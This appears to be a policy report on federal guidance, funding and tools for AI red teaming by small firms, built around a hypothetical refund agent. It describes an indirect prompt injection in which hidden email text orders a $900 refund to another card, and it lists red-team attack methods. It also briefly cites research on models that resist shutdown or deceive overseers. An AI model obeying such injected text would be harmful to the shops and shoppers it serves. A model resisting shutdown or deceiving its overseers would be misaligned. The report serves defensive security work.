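# US Government Support for AI Red Teaming by Smaller Developers: Guidelines, Funding and Tools

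## What AI red teaming is, who smaller developers are, and which federal bodies are involved

AI red teaming is structured adversarial testing of an AI system. Testers attack the system, by hand or with programs, to find flaws, harmful behavior and security holes before malicious actors do. Large AI laboratories employ teams for this, but most of the smaller firms that build products on their models do not. US policymakers could help these firms in several ways.

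*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition close to the one above, describing red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, calls it a "third-party" evaluation, which taken literally would exclude a firm that attacks its own product. The broader definition suits small firms better, since they may have nobody else to do the testing.

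### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. By the 1980s, the National Security Agency (NSA) had red teams probing the security of classified systems, and in the 1990s organizations hired "tiger teams" to test their own defenses in much the same way. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon also used the term for units it set up to argue against plans and break up groupthink.

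Majumdar and colleagues think AI testers kept only the attacking part of red teaming and dropped the arguing that used to go with it. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming". Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

The speed of that adoption left two communities that hardly overlap. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a paper led from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, used a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cybersecurity red teams. Every AI paper reported an attack on an AI component; not one of the cybersecurity papers did. The AI papers, for their part, reported no scanning of the surrounding system and no planning stage before the attack. (Published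 papers are an imperfect guide to what working testers do, and commercial testers have little reason to publish.)

### A ten-person firm and its refund agent

The gap between those communities matters most for a firm whose product is part model and part ordinary software. An example is a ten-person firm with no security specialist that sells a customer service agent to online shops. The agent reads email from the shops' customers and issues refunds.

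The firm rents its model from a foundation model provider, a company that trains general-purpose models and supplies them to others. The supplied model is the product's base model, and it can be hosted or downloadable. The refund firm uses a hosted model, which stays on the provider's servers. The firm sends text over the internet and gets text back, but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. A downloadable model comes as a file of weights, which a firm can run on its own machines.

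An AI agent is a system in which a model plans and takes actions through tools such as email, browsers or code. In this case it works roughly like so:

1. An email arrives. The firm's program joins its text to some standing instructions (be polite, refund within 30 days, never pay more than the order cost) and sends the lot to the provider.
2. The model returns either a reply to the customer or a request to use a tool, for instance "refund order 1182, $40".
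3. The firm's own code carries out that request through a payment company.

So the model never touches any money. It produces text, and code that the firm wrote determines what the text sets in motion.

Now suppose an attacker emails an ordinary complaint about a broken kettle and adds, in white letters on a white background, that the manager has approved a refund of $900 to a different card. This is an indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model as its user. An indirect injection can work because the model receives the firm's instructions and the attacker's email as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell which instructions it should follow. If the agent pays the $900, it has carried out the attacker's task, which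 is called agent hijacking.

### Which faults are whose

Part of the fault is in the model, which treated a stranger's sentence as an order. The firm can reword its standing instructions and filter incoming mail, but it cannot retrain a model it only rents. The same goes for a model that invents a refund policy, or that resists an attack in English and gives way to it in Portuguese. (Most testing of language models, as Majumdar and colleagues note, happens only in English.)

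The firm is responsible for the other weaknesses. Its refund function will send any amount to any card. Its code never checks that the person writing is the person who placed the order. The agent's database password gives access to every customer's records, though the task needs only one customer's. No human approves large payments. A competent programmer could fix all of this without knowing anything about machine learning, and the fixes would reduce what an attacker gains from the injection. If the function pays only the card that bought the kettle, and never more than the kettle cost, the hidden sentence can still fool the model, but the attacker gets at most an undeserved refund on a real purchase.

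Sinha and colleagues write that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls, and that components that are each safe alone can be unsafe together. For example, it may be tolerable for one agent to look up any customer's address and for another to email strangers, but a single agent that can do both could leak addresses to anyone who asks.

Model-level red teaming attacks the model by itself, with a tester sending it prompts and studying the responses. System-level red teaming attacks the whole product, including the code, the permissions, the payment link and the people who oversee it. Sinha and colleagues observe that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether that is the AI or the software around it.

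Majumdar and colleagues draw a similar line between "micro-level" and "macro-level" red teaming, but their macro level covers much more than an attack on a finished product. It spans seven stages, from a system's conception to its retirement. In the first, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all. The refund firm could reasonably ask this, since a web form with a box for the order number might be enough. But Majumdar and colleagues also want policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the product's field on the team. A firm of ten does not have those people, so its system-level testing will mostly mean attacking the running product.

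A red team hired for a week might try the following:

- hide instructions in the body of an email, in an attached receipt and in a long forwarded thread, in several wordings and languages
- claim a refund on somebody else's order, or claim the same one twice
- ask the agent, politely, to confirm another customer's address
- ignore the model altogether and attack the firm's login page, or look for the password to its payment account in code that the firm has left public

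Ordinary methods are enough, because real attacks are often cruder than those in academic papers, a point Majumdar and colleagues take from earlier work. The team would then rank the problems it found, and the firm would fix them and run the attacks again, because a fix can create a new vulnerability. Majumdar and colleagues warn that the exercise is only for show if the firm skips this last step.

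### Counting successes

The usual measure of such a test is the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker's goal is reached. These two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the team attacks 40 customer-service tasks five times each, for 200 attempts in all. Ten attempts end in a wrongful refund, and those ten fall on eight different tasks. The rate is 5% if the team counts attempts (10/200) and 20% if it counts tasks (8/40). One firm's 5% and a rival's 20% may therefore not be comparable.

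A low success rate per attempt offers little protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each hostile email has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who sends 20 has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Assuming independence understates the risk, since a real attacker learns from failed attempts.

### How far this is ordinary software testing

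Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming belongs inside the testing regime that software engineers have used for more than four decades. In their view, people who think AI needs something new overlook that ordinary software can also be dangerous and erratic. Flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, led to several deaths, and changing a byte or so of input can give an attacker control of a web server. They grant that AI needs some adaptation, but not enough to justify a separate approach. Sinha and colleagues also want to merge AI red teaming with software testing. They report the opposing view that AI differs in kind from other software and needs its own centers for disclosing flaws and its own bounty programs for finding them.

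Spring and Bawa seem clearly right about the refund firm's half of the product. Their case is weaker for the model's half, because a programmer can often close an ordinary security hole with a small code change, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. For over a decade, researchers have studied images doctored to fool classifiers, but they have made little progress on robustness. Sinha and colleagues answer that security engineers already manage a few unfixable flaws, such as the Spectre family in modern processors, by adding layers of defense and making attacks harder. They recommend the same approach for AI, with designs that do not depend on the model being perfectly secure.

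It also matters whether a model is hosted or its weights are released for download. The provider of a hosted model can retrain it or add filters, and every customer gets the change, whether they want it or not. Once a provider has released the weights, it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, and an attacker can study an identical copy for as long as they like.

### Who counts as a smaller developer

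In this report, a smaller developer is a firm without a dedicated AI security team, usually one that builds a product on another company's model. Headcount is only a rough proxy, since a regional insurer with 900 employees and a chatbot might qualify, while a startup of fifteen security researchers would not. Smaller developers are responsible for a product whose underlying model they cannot fully inspect or repair, and they have no specialist to tell them which of the product's failures they caused.

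### The federal bodies

This report refers often to four federal bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes standards and guidelines that are mostly voluntary for private firms. One example is its catalog of attacks on AI systems and defenses against them, first published in January 2024 and since revised. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests models, makes voluntary agreements with developers, and helps write guidance. Its evaluations concentrate on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, rather than on commercial errors such as a wrongful refund. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) handles civilian cybersecurity. Spring and Bawa reported before June 2025 that CISA's partners inside and outside government had begun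 to ask for penetration tests of language models, though the service may have changed since. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence and protects national security systems, the government networks that carry classified and military information.

CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary document published in October 2026. Much of its advice would suit the refund firm, such as giving an agent only the access its task requires, restricting its network connections to a short list, and red-teaming the controls before relying on them. But the agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Its central definition covers agents that exceed their bounds without being instructed to. A footnote counts actions caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the definition excludes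 the refund firm's main worry.

### One center, three names

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI on June 3, 2025 (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but its role had changed little. In 2025 NIST described the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research on commercial AI systems. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the same description, with "SI" in place of "AI".

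The new initials come from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), the change applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not alter existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants. The President's science adviser is to propose a new legal definition. For now, the order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set.

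This can badly mislead a newcomer, because "superintelligence" in the industry usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. In a federal document from late 2026, the term can include a spam filter and certainly includes the refund agent. Usage has not settled. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on the websites of several departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

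### Forms of support

The federal government could help a firm like this one with guidelines, funding and tools. Guidelines would cover what to test and which permissions to restrict. Funding could pay for an outside red team or go to the public bodies that help such firms, including CAISI. Tools would be free software that the firm could use to send its agent a few hundred hostile emails and count the resulting refunds.

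The government could also ask or require the suppliers of the underlying models to make those models more resistant to attack, or to share the results of their own tests. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the subject of the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), already provides a framework of sorts for federal dealings with AI companies over security. These measures would affect the refund firm only through the model it rents and would not change its refund function.

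## The arguments for and against public support

The refund firm would welcome free testing, but firms accept almost any free help, so this is weak evidence that the government should pay for it. Economists usually recommend public money only when they have reason to think that firms left alone would buy too little of something, counting everyone's costs and benefits, and that the government could improve on the result.

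### Why firms may test too little

An insecure product can harm people who had no part in making it, which economists call an externality. If the refund agent leaks shoppers' addresses, the firm may lose a client, but the leak also harms shoppers, who never chose the firm and had no say in how it tested the agent.

A hypothetical example shows how this distorts the decision. Suppose a round of red teaming costs $20,000 and cuts the chance of a serious leak over the next year from 10% to 4%. A leak would cost the firm $200,000 and outsiders another $300,000. On average, the test saves the firm $12,000 (6% of $200,000), so a firm that counts only its own losses will skip it. But the test saves the firm and outsiders a combined $30,000 (6% of $500,000), which is more than it costs.

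Harm of this kind can travel a long way. In about February 2026, malware infected Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool. According to Trend Micro, attackers used access tokens from Context.ai to get into Vercel, a company that hosts other firms' websites and applications, and so exposed settings from some of its customers' projects. Cryptocurrency developers then had to replace their access keys, according to the OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026). (This was ordinary credential theft. Red-teaming Context.ai's model would not have prevented it.)

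Not every failure is an externality, though. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argues for federal research money but concedes that companies do fix failures that reduce their own profits, such as bad customer service from chatbots. A wrongful refund is similar, because the shop notices the missing $900, complains, and may cancel its contract. But a shopper whose address is leaked may never learn which company leaked it. The externality argument is therefore stronger for the refund firm's database access than for its refund function.

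A separate problem is that individual firms may have too little reason to pay for knowledge of attacks, even when many firms would benefit. Suppose a tester discovers that a model obeys instructions placed in the quoted part of a forwarded email. Every firm that builds on the model can use the discovery without preventing others from using it. If the discovery costs $10,000 to make and is worth $500 to each of 400 firms, it is worth $200,000 in total, but no single firm has a reason to pay the $10,000.

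Firms could share what they know without any subsidy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on NIST's Request for Information* (2026) attributes some of their reluctance to do so to antitrust law. US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A 2014 policy statement still reassures companies that share technical information about cyber threats, but it was written for data such as malicious web addresses and file signatures. The institute, which favors free markets, wants the statement to cover patterns of indirect prompt injection too. This would cost taxpayers very little and looks worth doing. But it would only make sharing easier, and firms that have never tested their agents have no results to share.

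Testing also has a fixed cost, which is higher per employee for small firms. DefenseScoop reported estimates that a cybersecurity certification the Pentagon proposed for some of its contractors would cost a small company nearly $105,000 and a larger one about $118,000. That is about $5,250 per employee for a company of 20 people and $59 for one of 2,000. This difference is not by itself a market failure. Accounting also costs small firms more per employee, and few people think the government should pay for it. But the fixed cost does affect what form help should take. If the expensive part is working out which attacks to try and writing software to try them, one organization can do that once for thousands of firms.

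Finally, the government has information that firms lack. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon et al., 2024) points out that some testing needs classified or highly specialized knowledge, such as knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons, and that government agencies are among those that have it. This is a good argument for federal testing of foundation models. It is a much weaker argument for supporting the refund firm, unless agencies also know which tricks criminals now use on commercial agents and are willing to share that knowledge.

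### How much developers test and disclose

If firms do buy too little testing, it should be visible in their practices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) is the most detailed public record of agent developers' practices. It covers the 30 agents, out of 95 candidates, that met its criteria at the end of 2025. Each had to act through tools with little supervision, handle general tasks, and be available for the public to use without programming. Each also needed some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

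Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and another annotator reviewed every entry. They did not test the agents. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, and only four made substantive comments. Of the 240 safety entries (eight per agent), 135 had no information.

| What Staufer and colleagues found in public documents | Agents, out of 30 |
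|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by third parties | 23 |
| Documented testing by third parties | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |

The gaps were widest for agents that automate business tasks, the category closest to the refund agent. For these agents, 66% of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat products.

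An empty entry means that the researchers found nothing public, not that nobody ran a test. HubSpot, for example, had an outside company penetration-test its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results. A firm may have decent reasons for keeping a list of its weaknesses private. The index is therefore good evidence that buyers cannot tell a well-tested agent from an untested one, but only indirect evidence of how much testing goes on. If buyers cannot see the difference, a firm that tests carefully cannot easily charge more for it.

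The index can show almost nothing about small firms. Staufer and colleagues chose prominent products and left out agents built for a single domain, so the refund agent would not have qualified on either count. They note that smaller developers may behave differently. The large AI companies in their sample reported most thoroughly. Firms of ten people may report even less than the rest of the sample, but this is a guess.

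A survey in *AlphaEval* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark for agents, provides more direct evidence. It covers 27 AI product companies with ties to a startup accelerator, out of 50 invited. At 70.4% of them, developers did the testing as a side task, and 11.1% relied entirely on user feedback after launch. Only 11.1% had structured test sets with automated pipelines, and 63% reported low confidence that a new version of their product was better than the last. These answers concern product quality rather than resistance to attack, and the companies may not be American, since one of the benchmark's sample tasks is to build an app for the Chinese platform WeChat. Still, a firm that cannot tell whether its last update improved the product is unlikely to know whether the update made it easier to hijack.

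*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams, from startups to global companies, and a survey of people working on 86 deployed systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set for evaluating their agents. The teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and tended to rely on the agent's design for security, for example by letting it read data but not change it. This can be reasonable, since an agent that can only read data cannot make a $900 payment. But 52% of the surveyed systems served the company's own employees, whereas the refund agent moves money and takes email from strangers.

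None of these sources counts how many small American firms red-team their agents, and that is the number the argument most needs.

### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that several free red-teaming tools already exist, and commercial testers will attack a product for a fee that need not be ruinous. Ee and colleagues report that OpenAI paid outside experts about $100 an hour to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, for 10 to 40 hours each. At that rate, a 40-hour week of one expert's time would cost the refund firm $4,000, though a security company would presumably charge more. Supporters of public help can reply that somebody still has to run a tool and judge which results matter, and that in most of the startups in *AlphaEval* this person is a developer with another job to do. That reply is fair, but it supports guidance and training far better than it supports paying for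 another tool.

Public money may also replace private money. A Cato Institute article on research subsidies argues that if officials fund the most commercially promising proposals, they will pick projects that firms would have financed anyway. The program will then have many successes, but they would have happened without it.

Most of the relevant evidence comes from the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies give research money to small firms. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, estimated that the grants displaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, found that early-stage grants from the Department of Energy roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, with stronger effects for firms short of cash. According to the NBER's *Mechanisms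 and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell found no measurable effect from the later, larger grants apart from a small rise in patenting. An older survey of 35 years of studies, by Toole (1999) and co-authors, called the findings "ambivalent".

The two main studies conflict less than they seem to, since Wallsten estimated what firms spent on research and Howell mostly measured what happened to them afterwards. Howell's comparison is probably more trustworthy because it used the department's ranking of applicants to compare firms just above the cutoff with similar firms just below it. But both studies concern research, not security testing. Applied to red teaming, they suggest that a small grant to a firm that has never tested would displace little private spending, while a large grant to a firm with a testing budget could displace a lot. An open competition might well reach the wrong firms,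 because Wallsten found that larger firms and those already doing more research won more of the grants.

One objection to government guidance is that it goes out of date. Ee and colleagues warned in February 2024 that rigid methods for evaluating models might quickly become obsolete, and advised NIST to specify outcomes instead. Political changes can make guidance outdated as quickly as technical ones. Ee and colleagues were responding to a request that NIST had issued under a 2023 executive order, and a new president rescinded that order within a year of their response. The objection is strongest against lists of specific attacks. A rule that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase will outlast several generations of models, because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

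A harder problem is that a firm can pass a test and still be insecure. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field has no consensus on the scope of AI red teaming or the criteria for judging it. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) warns that red teaming may become "security theater", and that repeating an exercise with the same kind of testers does not necessarily increase coverage.

Even a perfect score on an honest test does not prove to a buyer that an AI agent is secure. Suppose testers send the refund agent 200 hostile emails and none succeeds. If the emails are independent and resemble real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (roughly 3 divided by 200) at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who sends 100 emails will probably get at least one through. Real attackers will also try things the testers did not think of.

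A government seal reading "red-teamed" could do harm by leading shops to trust an agent with more money than they otherwise would. A report that lists the attacks, the number of attempts, the date and the product version is much less misleading. Public money might even help, because a tester paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Ee and colleagues suggest public funding or publicly provided computing power as ways to protect testers' independence.

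The last objection is that when the government pays to test products that firms rushed to market, it rewards rushing and unfairly removes the advantage of competitors that paid for their own testing. Critics can add that lawsuits deal with externalities more cheaply. In the invented example above, a firm liable for the whole $500,000 would buy the test without a subsidy.

Liability is a limited deterrent for firms this small, however. A company with $150,000 in the bank cannot pay $500,000 in damages, so it has no financial reason to guard against the other $350,000 of the loss. It is also often unclear whom to sue. Staufer and colleagues describe a chain from model provider to platform to agent builder to the business that uses the agent, in which no one is clearly responsible. The objection is therefore a strong one against funding individual products, but it hardly applies to published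 guidance, which careful and careless firms can both read.

### When voluntary standards become binding

Even voluntary guidance has drawbacks. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) expect a voluntary NIST standard for agents to become compulsory in practice. (Wallsten, the institute's president, also wrote the study of small-business grants.) Courts would treat the standard as the benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, federal agencies would write it into their purchasing requirements, and insurers would use it to decide whom to cover.

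The refund firm would face this when it applies for insurance and the insurer asks whether the firm's agent conforms to the standard. If the agent does not, the firm pays more or goes without cover, and a large retailer may then refuse to sign with it.

Wallsten and Oh Lam see two dangers for competition. The first is that compliance costs weigh more on smaller firms. Only one trade group, the App Association, raised this point directly in a federal consultation earlier in 2026. The second is that a standard built around one technical design favors the company whose products already match it. Their main example is agent identity, the credentials an agent uses to prove what it is and what it may do. Several companies are promoting their own systems as the foundation. If NIST chose one company's design, every other firm would have to build its products to fit, and the chosen company would keep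 a lasting advantage.

They do not think that capture, in which an industry's leading firms bend the rules to suit themselves, is a major problem yet. The companies that sent comments work at many levels of the business, including models, cloud hosting, identity and monitoring. They see no level as concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework.

This is plausible for identity and monitoring but harder to accept for models. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The three suppliers compete, but some of their interests coincide. All three would presumably prefer a standard that puts the duty to test on the firm that builds the product. A varied list of commenters is also weak evidence of a fragmented market, because anyone can send a comment.

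Supporters of public guidance want careless firms to bear more of the harm they cause, and courts, purchasers and insurers would make them do so. Without that pressure, the firms most in need of the guidance could ignore it. A short standard that is cheap to follow could also protect the refund firm, which could show a court that it had done what NIST recommended. Much therefore depends on the cost of complying. Wallsten and Oh Lam ask NIST to weigh the effects on competition while it is still writing the standards. They do not claim that these effects will necessarily be harmful.

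### Facts that would decide the matter

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and federal programs and experiments can supply some of them.

- What stops smaller developers from testing? If they lack money, grants or vouchers could help. If they lack know-how, guidance would do more for less. If they simply see no benefit to themselves, neither will achieve much without pressure from customers, insurers or courts.
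- Does an attack that works on one product work on others? The more attacks carry over, the more a single public discovery is worth. If each product fails in its own way, every firm needs its own test.
- Does testing by people without special expertise lead to fixes that hold up against a determined attacker? Shared tools are a bargain if it does. If only experts find the serious holes, free software will mostly produce false assurance.
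- How long do results stay useful? A finding that expires with the next version of a model calls for a permanent service, which is a much larger commitment than a one-time publication.
- Would the firms that receive help have tested anyway? A program can find out by comparing them with similar firms that narrowly missed out, as Howell did, but only if it records who applied and how they ranked.
- What does it cost a firm of ten to follow federal guidance, and do insurers and large customers demand it? If the cost is high and the demand common, guidance meant to help small developers could drive some of them out of the market.

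## The 2026 federal consultation on securing AI agents

In January 2026, CAISI began consulting the public on securing AI agents through a request for information, a notice with questions that anyone may answer. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on January 8 and gave people 60 days to reply. According to NIST's announcement (2026), CAISI wanted to use the answers in future voluntary guidelines and in its own tests of agents.

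### What CAISI asked

The request covers agents whose actions leave lasting changes outside the agent itself. The refund agent qualifies, since money leaves an account. A chatbot that only answers questions about delivery times does not. CAISI also set aside ordinary software flaws, such as a faulty login, to concentrate on risks that come from putting a machine-learning model inside the system. It named three:

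- attacks through the data that a model reads or learned from, including indirect prompt injection
- models with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that somebody planted on purpose
- models that nobody has tampered with but that pursue the wrong goal anyway

The questions themselves fall into five groups.

1. Threats: which ones are peculiar to agents, how they vary and change, whether they hold back adoption, and what happens when several agents interact.
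2. Security practices: what works inside the model, in the software around it and through human approval, how to patch an agent, and which existing frameworks apply (with a sub-question on why firms do not follow them).
3. Assessment: how to find weaknesses before launch and incidents afterwards, how to judge one particular agent, and what model developers should tell the firms that build on their models.
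4. The agent's surroundings: how to restrict what it can reach, undo what it has done and monitor it.
5. Everything else: which tools and resources would speed up good practice, where government help is most urgent, what to research, and what other countries and fields do.

The consultation has 24 lettered questions, many with several parts. CAISI marked nine as priorities for respondents with "limited bandwidth". The nine leave out the questions about what documentation a model supplier should provide and which tools or resources would help, both of which matter a good deal to a firm that rents its model.

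### Why agents might need guidance of their own

NIST already had plenty of guidance. The request lists six NIST publications as background, including a general framework for managing AI risk and a long catalog of security controls.

*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), a detailed response from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains how agents differ from ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit rules, whereas an agent's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers and can vary even when the input stays the same. Engineers can trace a failure in ordinary software to particular lines of code, but tracing one in a model is much harder. A break-in usually leaves evidence such as an altered file, but a hijacked agent may leave only an output that looks normal. (In the refund firm's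 payment log, the attacker's $900 would look like any other refund.) A programmer can fix a bug and test the fix, but a developer who retrains a model cannot easily confirm that the weakness is gone in situations nobody tested.

An agent may also take many steps before anyone looks, whereas a person has to read a chatbot's answer before it has any effect. Agents read web pages, emails and files that no user chose to show them. If an agent can save notes for later, a hostile instruction may end up in those notes and take effect long after the agent first read it.

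The contrast with ordinary software is slightly overstated. Hayum and colleagues write that developers can test such software exhaustively, but that is true of very small programs and of almost nothing a shop would buy. Spring and Bawa complain that people who call AI unprecedented forget how erratic normal software can be, which is partly fair here. But AI and ordinary software do differ in how they can be repaired, and a firm that cannot count on a patch has to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

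For that reason, Hayum and colleagues attribute the risk to the deployment rather than the model. Two agents built on the same model can pose very different levels of risk. The paper lists ten factors that determine the level, including the channels through which outsiders can reach the agent, the actions it may take, its isolation from sensitive systems, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and when a human must approve them. The owner of the refund firm could assess most of these factors without help.

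### Who answered

Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reported more than 930 submissions to the consultation from organizations and individuals, citing the official docket. Wallsten and Oh Lam, who reviewed the docket in June, counted over 80 substantive comments.

Both figures can be right, because the larger one counts all submissions and the smaller one counts only those that two reviewers considered substantive. The smaller figure, 80, is probably too low, because the reviewers' list of about 70 organizations omits some that sent detailed answers, such as the Center for a New American Security. Many of the remaining submissions presumably came from individuals.

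The 80 substantive comments are not all independent, so a position that appears in many of them may come from fewer sources than it seems. TechNet (2026), a trade group for technology companies, asked for guidance that combines deterministic controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses". A deterministic control is ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, such as a rule that blocks refunds to a new card. A reasoning-based defense might be a second model that judges whether a refund looks suspicious. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the leading model developers support, contains the same request in nearly the same words.

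NIST published its own summary in May 2026 as report AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, that security concerns hold back their adoption, and that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They saw several roles for government, including providing implementation guidance, helping with information sharing, and promoting standards.

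Most people who respond to a consultation on agent security think it matters, so their agreement on threats is unsurprising. The finding about adoption calls for more caution. The teams Pan and colleagues studied ranked quality and correctness above security, but those teams had already adopted agents, and the firms most worried about security may not have.

The abstract of AI 800-5 does not single out smaller organizations, and how much each of the three government roles would help them depends on the form it takes. On information-sharing, for example, Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, modeled on the existing one for ordinary software. The Agentic Futures Initiative preferred to share information through the centers that some industries run for their members. The refund firm could search a public database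 for the name of its model in five minutes. It would get less from a center that expects members to contribute reports, because it has none.

Google asked for benchmarks made for agents, and Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) presents research on how reliably agents work. Wallsten and Oh Lam summarize its argument as a call for standard reliability tests, on the grounds that critical infrastructure needs agents that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. A refund agent does not need to meet that standard. If it handled 20,000 emails a month, 99.9% reliability would mean 20 mistakes, and whether the firm could tolerate them depends on how large a refund the agent can pay.

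### Old frameworks or new ones

The most common position in Wallsten and Oh Lam's review was that NIST should extend its existing work, for instance with control overlays, which adapt a general catalog of security controls to one kind of system. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi, the telecommunications association USTelecom and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology all took this view. Almost no respondents wanted NIST to start from scratch.

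Commenters disagreed over how far existing frameworks cover agents. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) argues that they do not fully cover the national security weaknesses that agents introduce. Wallsten and Oh Lam report a narrower point from Anthropic and Microsoft, that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that had permission to act and caused harm anyway. For example, when the refund agent pays the attacker, nobody has broken in or stolen a password, and the agent has used exactly the access that the firm gave it.

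Extending these documents is less useful to a firm that has never read any of them. A bank's compliance staff already know the NIST catalog and can read an addition to it in an afternoon. The refund firm would have to read the catalog first, or somebody would have to write a version of the addition that makes sense on its own.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) proposed that CAISI develop a standard system of credentials, so that AI developers would reserve the most powerful hacking capabilities for traceable users with expertise and internal controls. The refund firm has no use for such capabilities, but a two-person security company, the sort it could afford to hire to test its refund agent, may well need them and could struggle to prove that it has internal controls. If CAISI takes up the idea, it should check how the scheme would affect small testers.

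### Voluntary or required

Trade associations argued against mandates, although this was partly beside the point because NIST is not a regulator and cannot impose them on private firms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warned that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful products without making anyone much safer. In the passages reported by Cybersecurity Dive, TechNet argued that premature mandates might lock in security methods before the field knows which ones are best.

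TechNet used aviation as its model, where regulators set standards for outcomes and let aircraft makers choose their designs. The comparison is a better argument for flexible rules than for voluntary ones, because an airline cannot choose to ignore the required outcomes.

CCC and CRA (2026), which represent computing researchers, were more practical. They wrote that NIST cannot make anyone adopt its advice, but it can create widely shared expectations by turning the vague phrase "human-in-the-loop" into testable practices. For agents that write software, they wanted NIST to define who is accountable, when a person must approve the agent's work, what records to keep of its changes, and how to measure whether the oversight is good enough. This approach seems more useful, since courts, insurers and large customers may turn a voluntary standard into a requirement whatever NIST intends.

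The safety groups were concerned with risks from the models themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, argued that companies and the public will adopt agents more readily once developers have dealt with "deeper security and trustworthiness issues". Its comment cites research on models that resist shutdown. Hayum and colleagues also discuss models that deceive their overseers with no attacker involved, and call for more careful training and for monitoring after release.

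A small firm that uses an AI agent to issue refunds cannot change how the model was trained, but the limits that protect the firm from a hijacked model also protect it from a misaligned one. If the refund function can pay only the card used for the purchase, it doesn't matter why the model tried to use another card. Guidance for small firms can therefore leave most of the debate about misalignment to model developers, at least while the firms' agents have powers as narrow as issuing refunds.

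### Principles or worked designs

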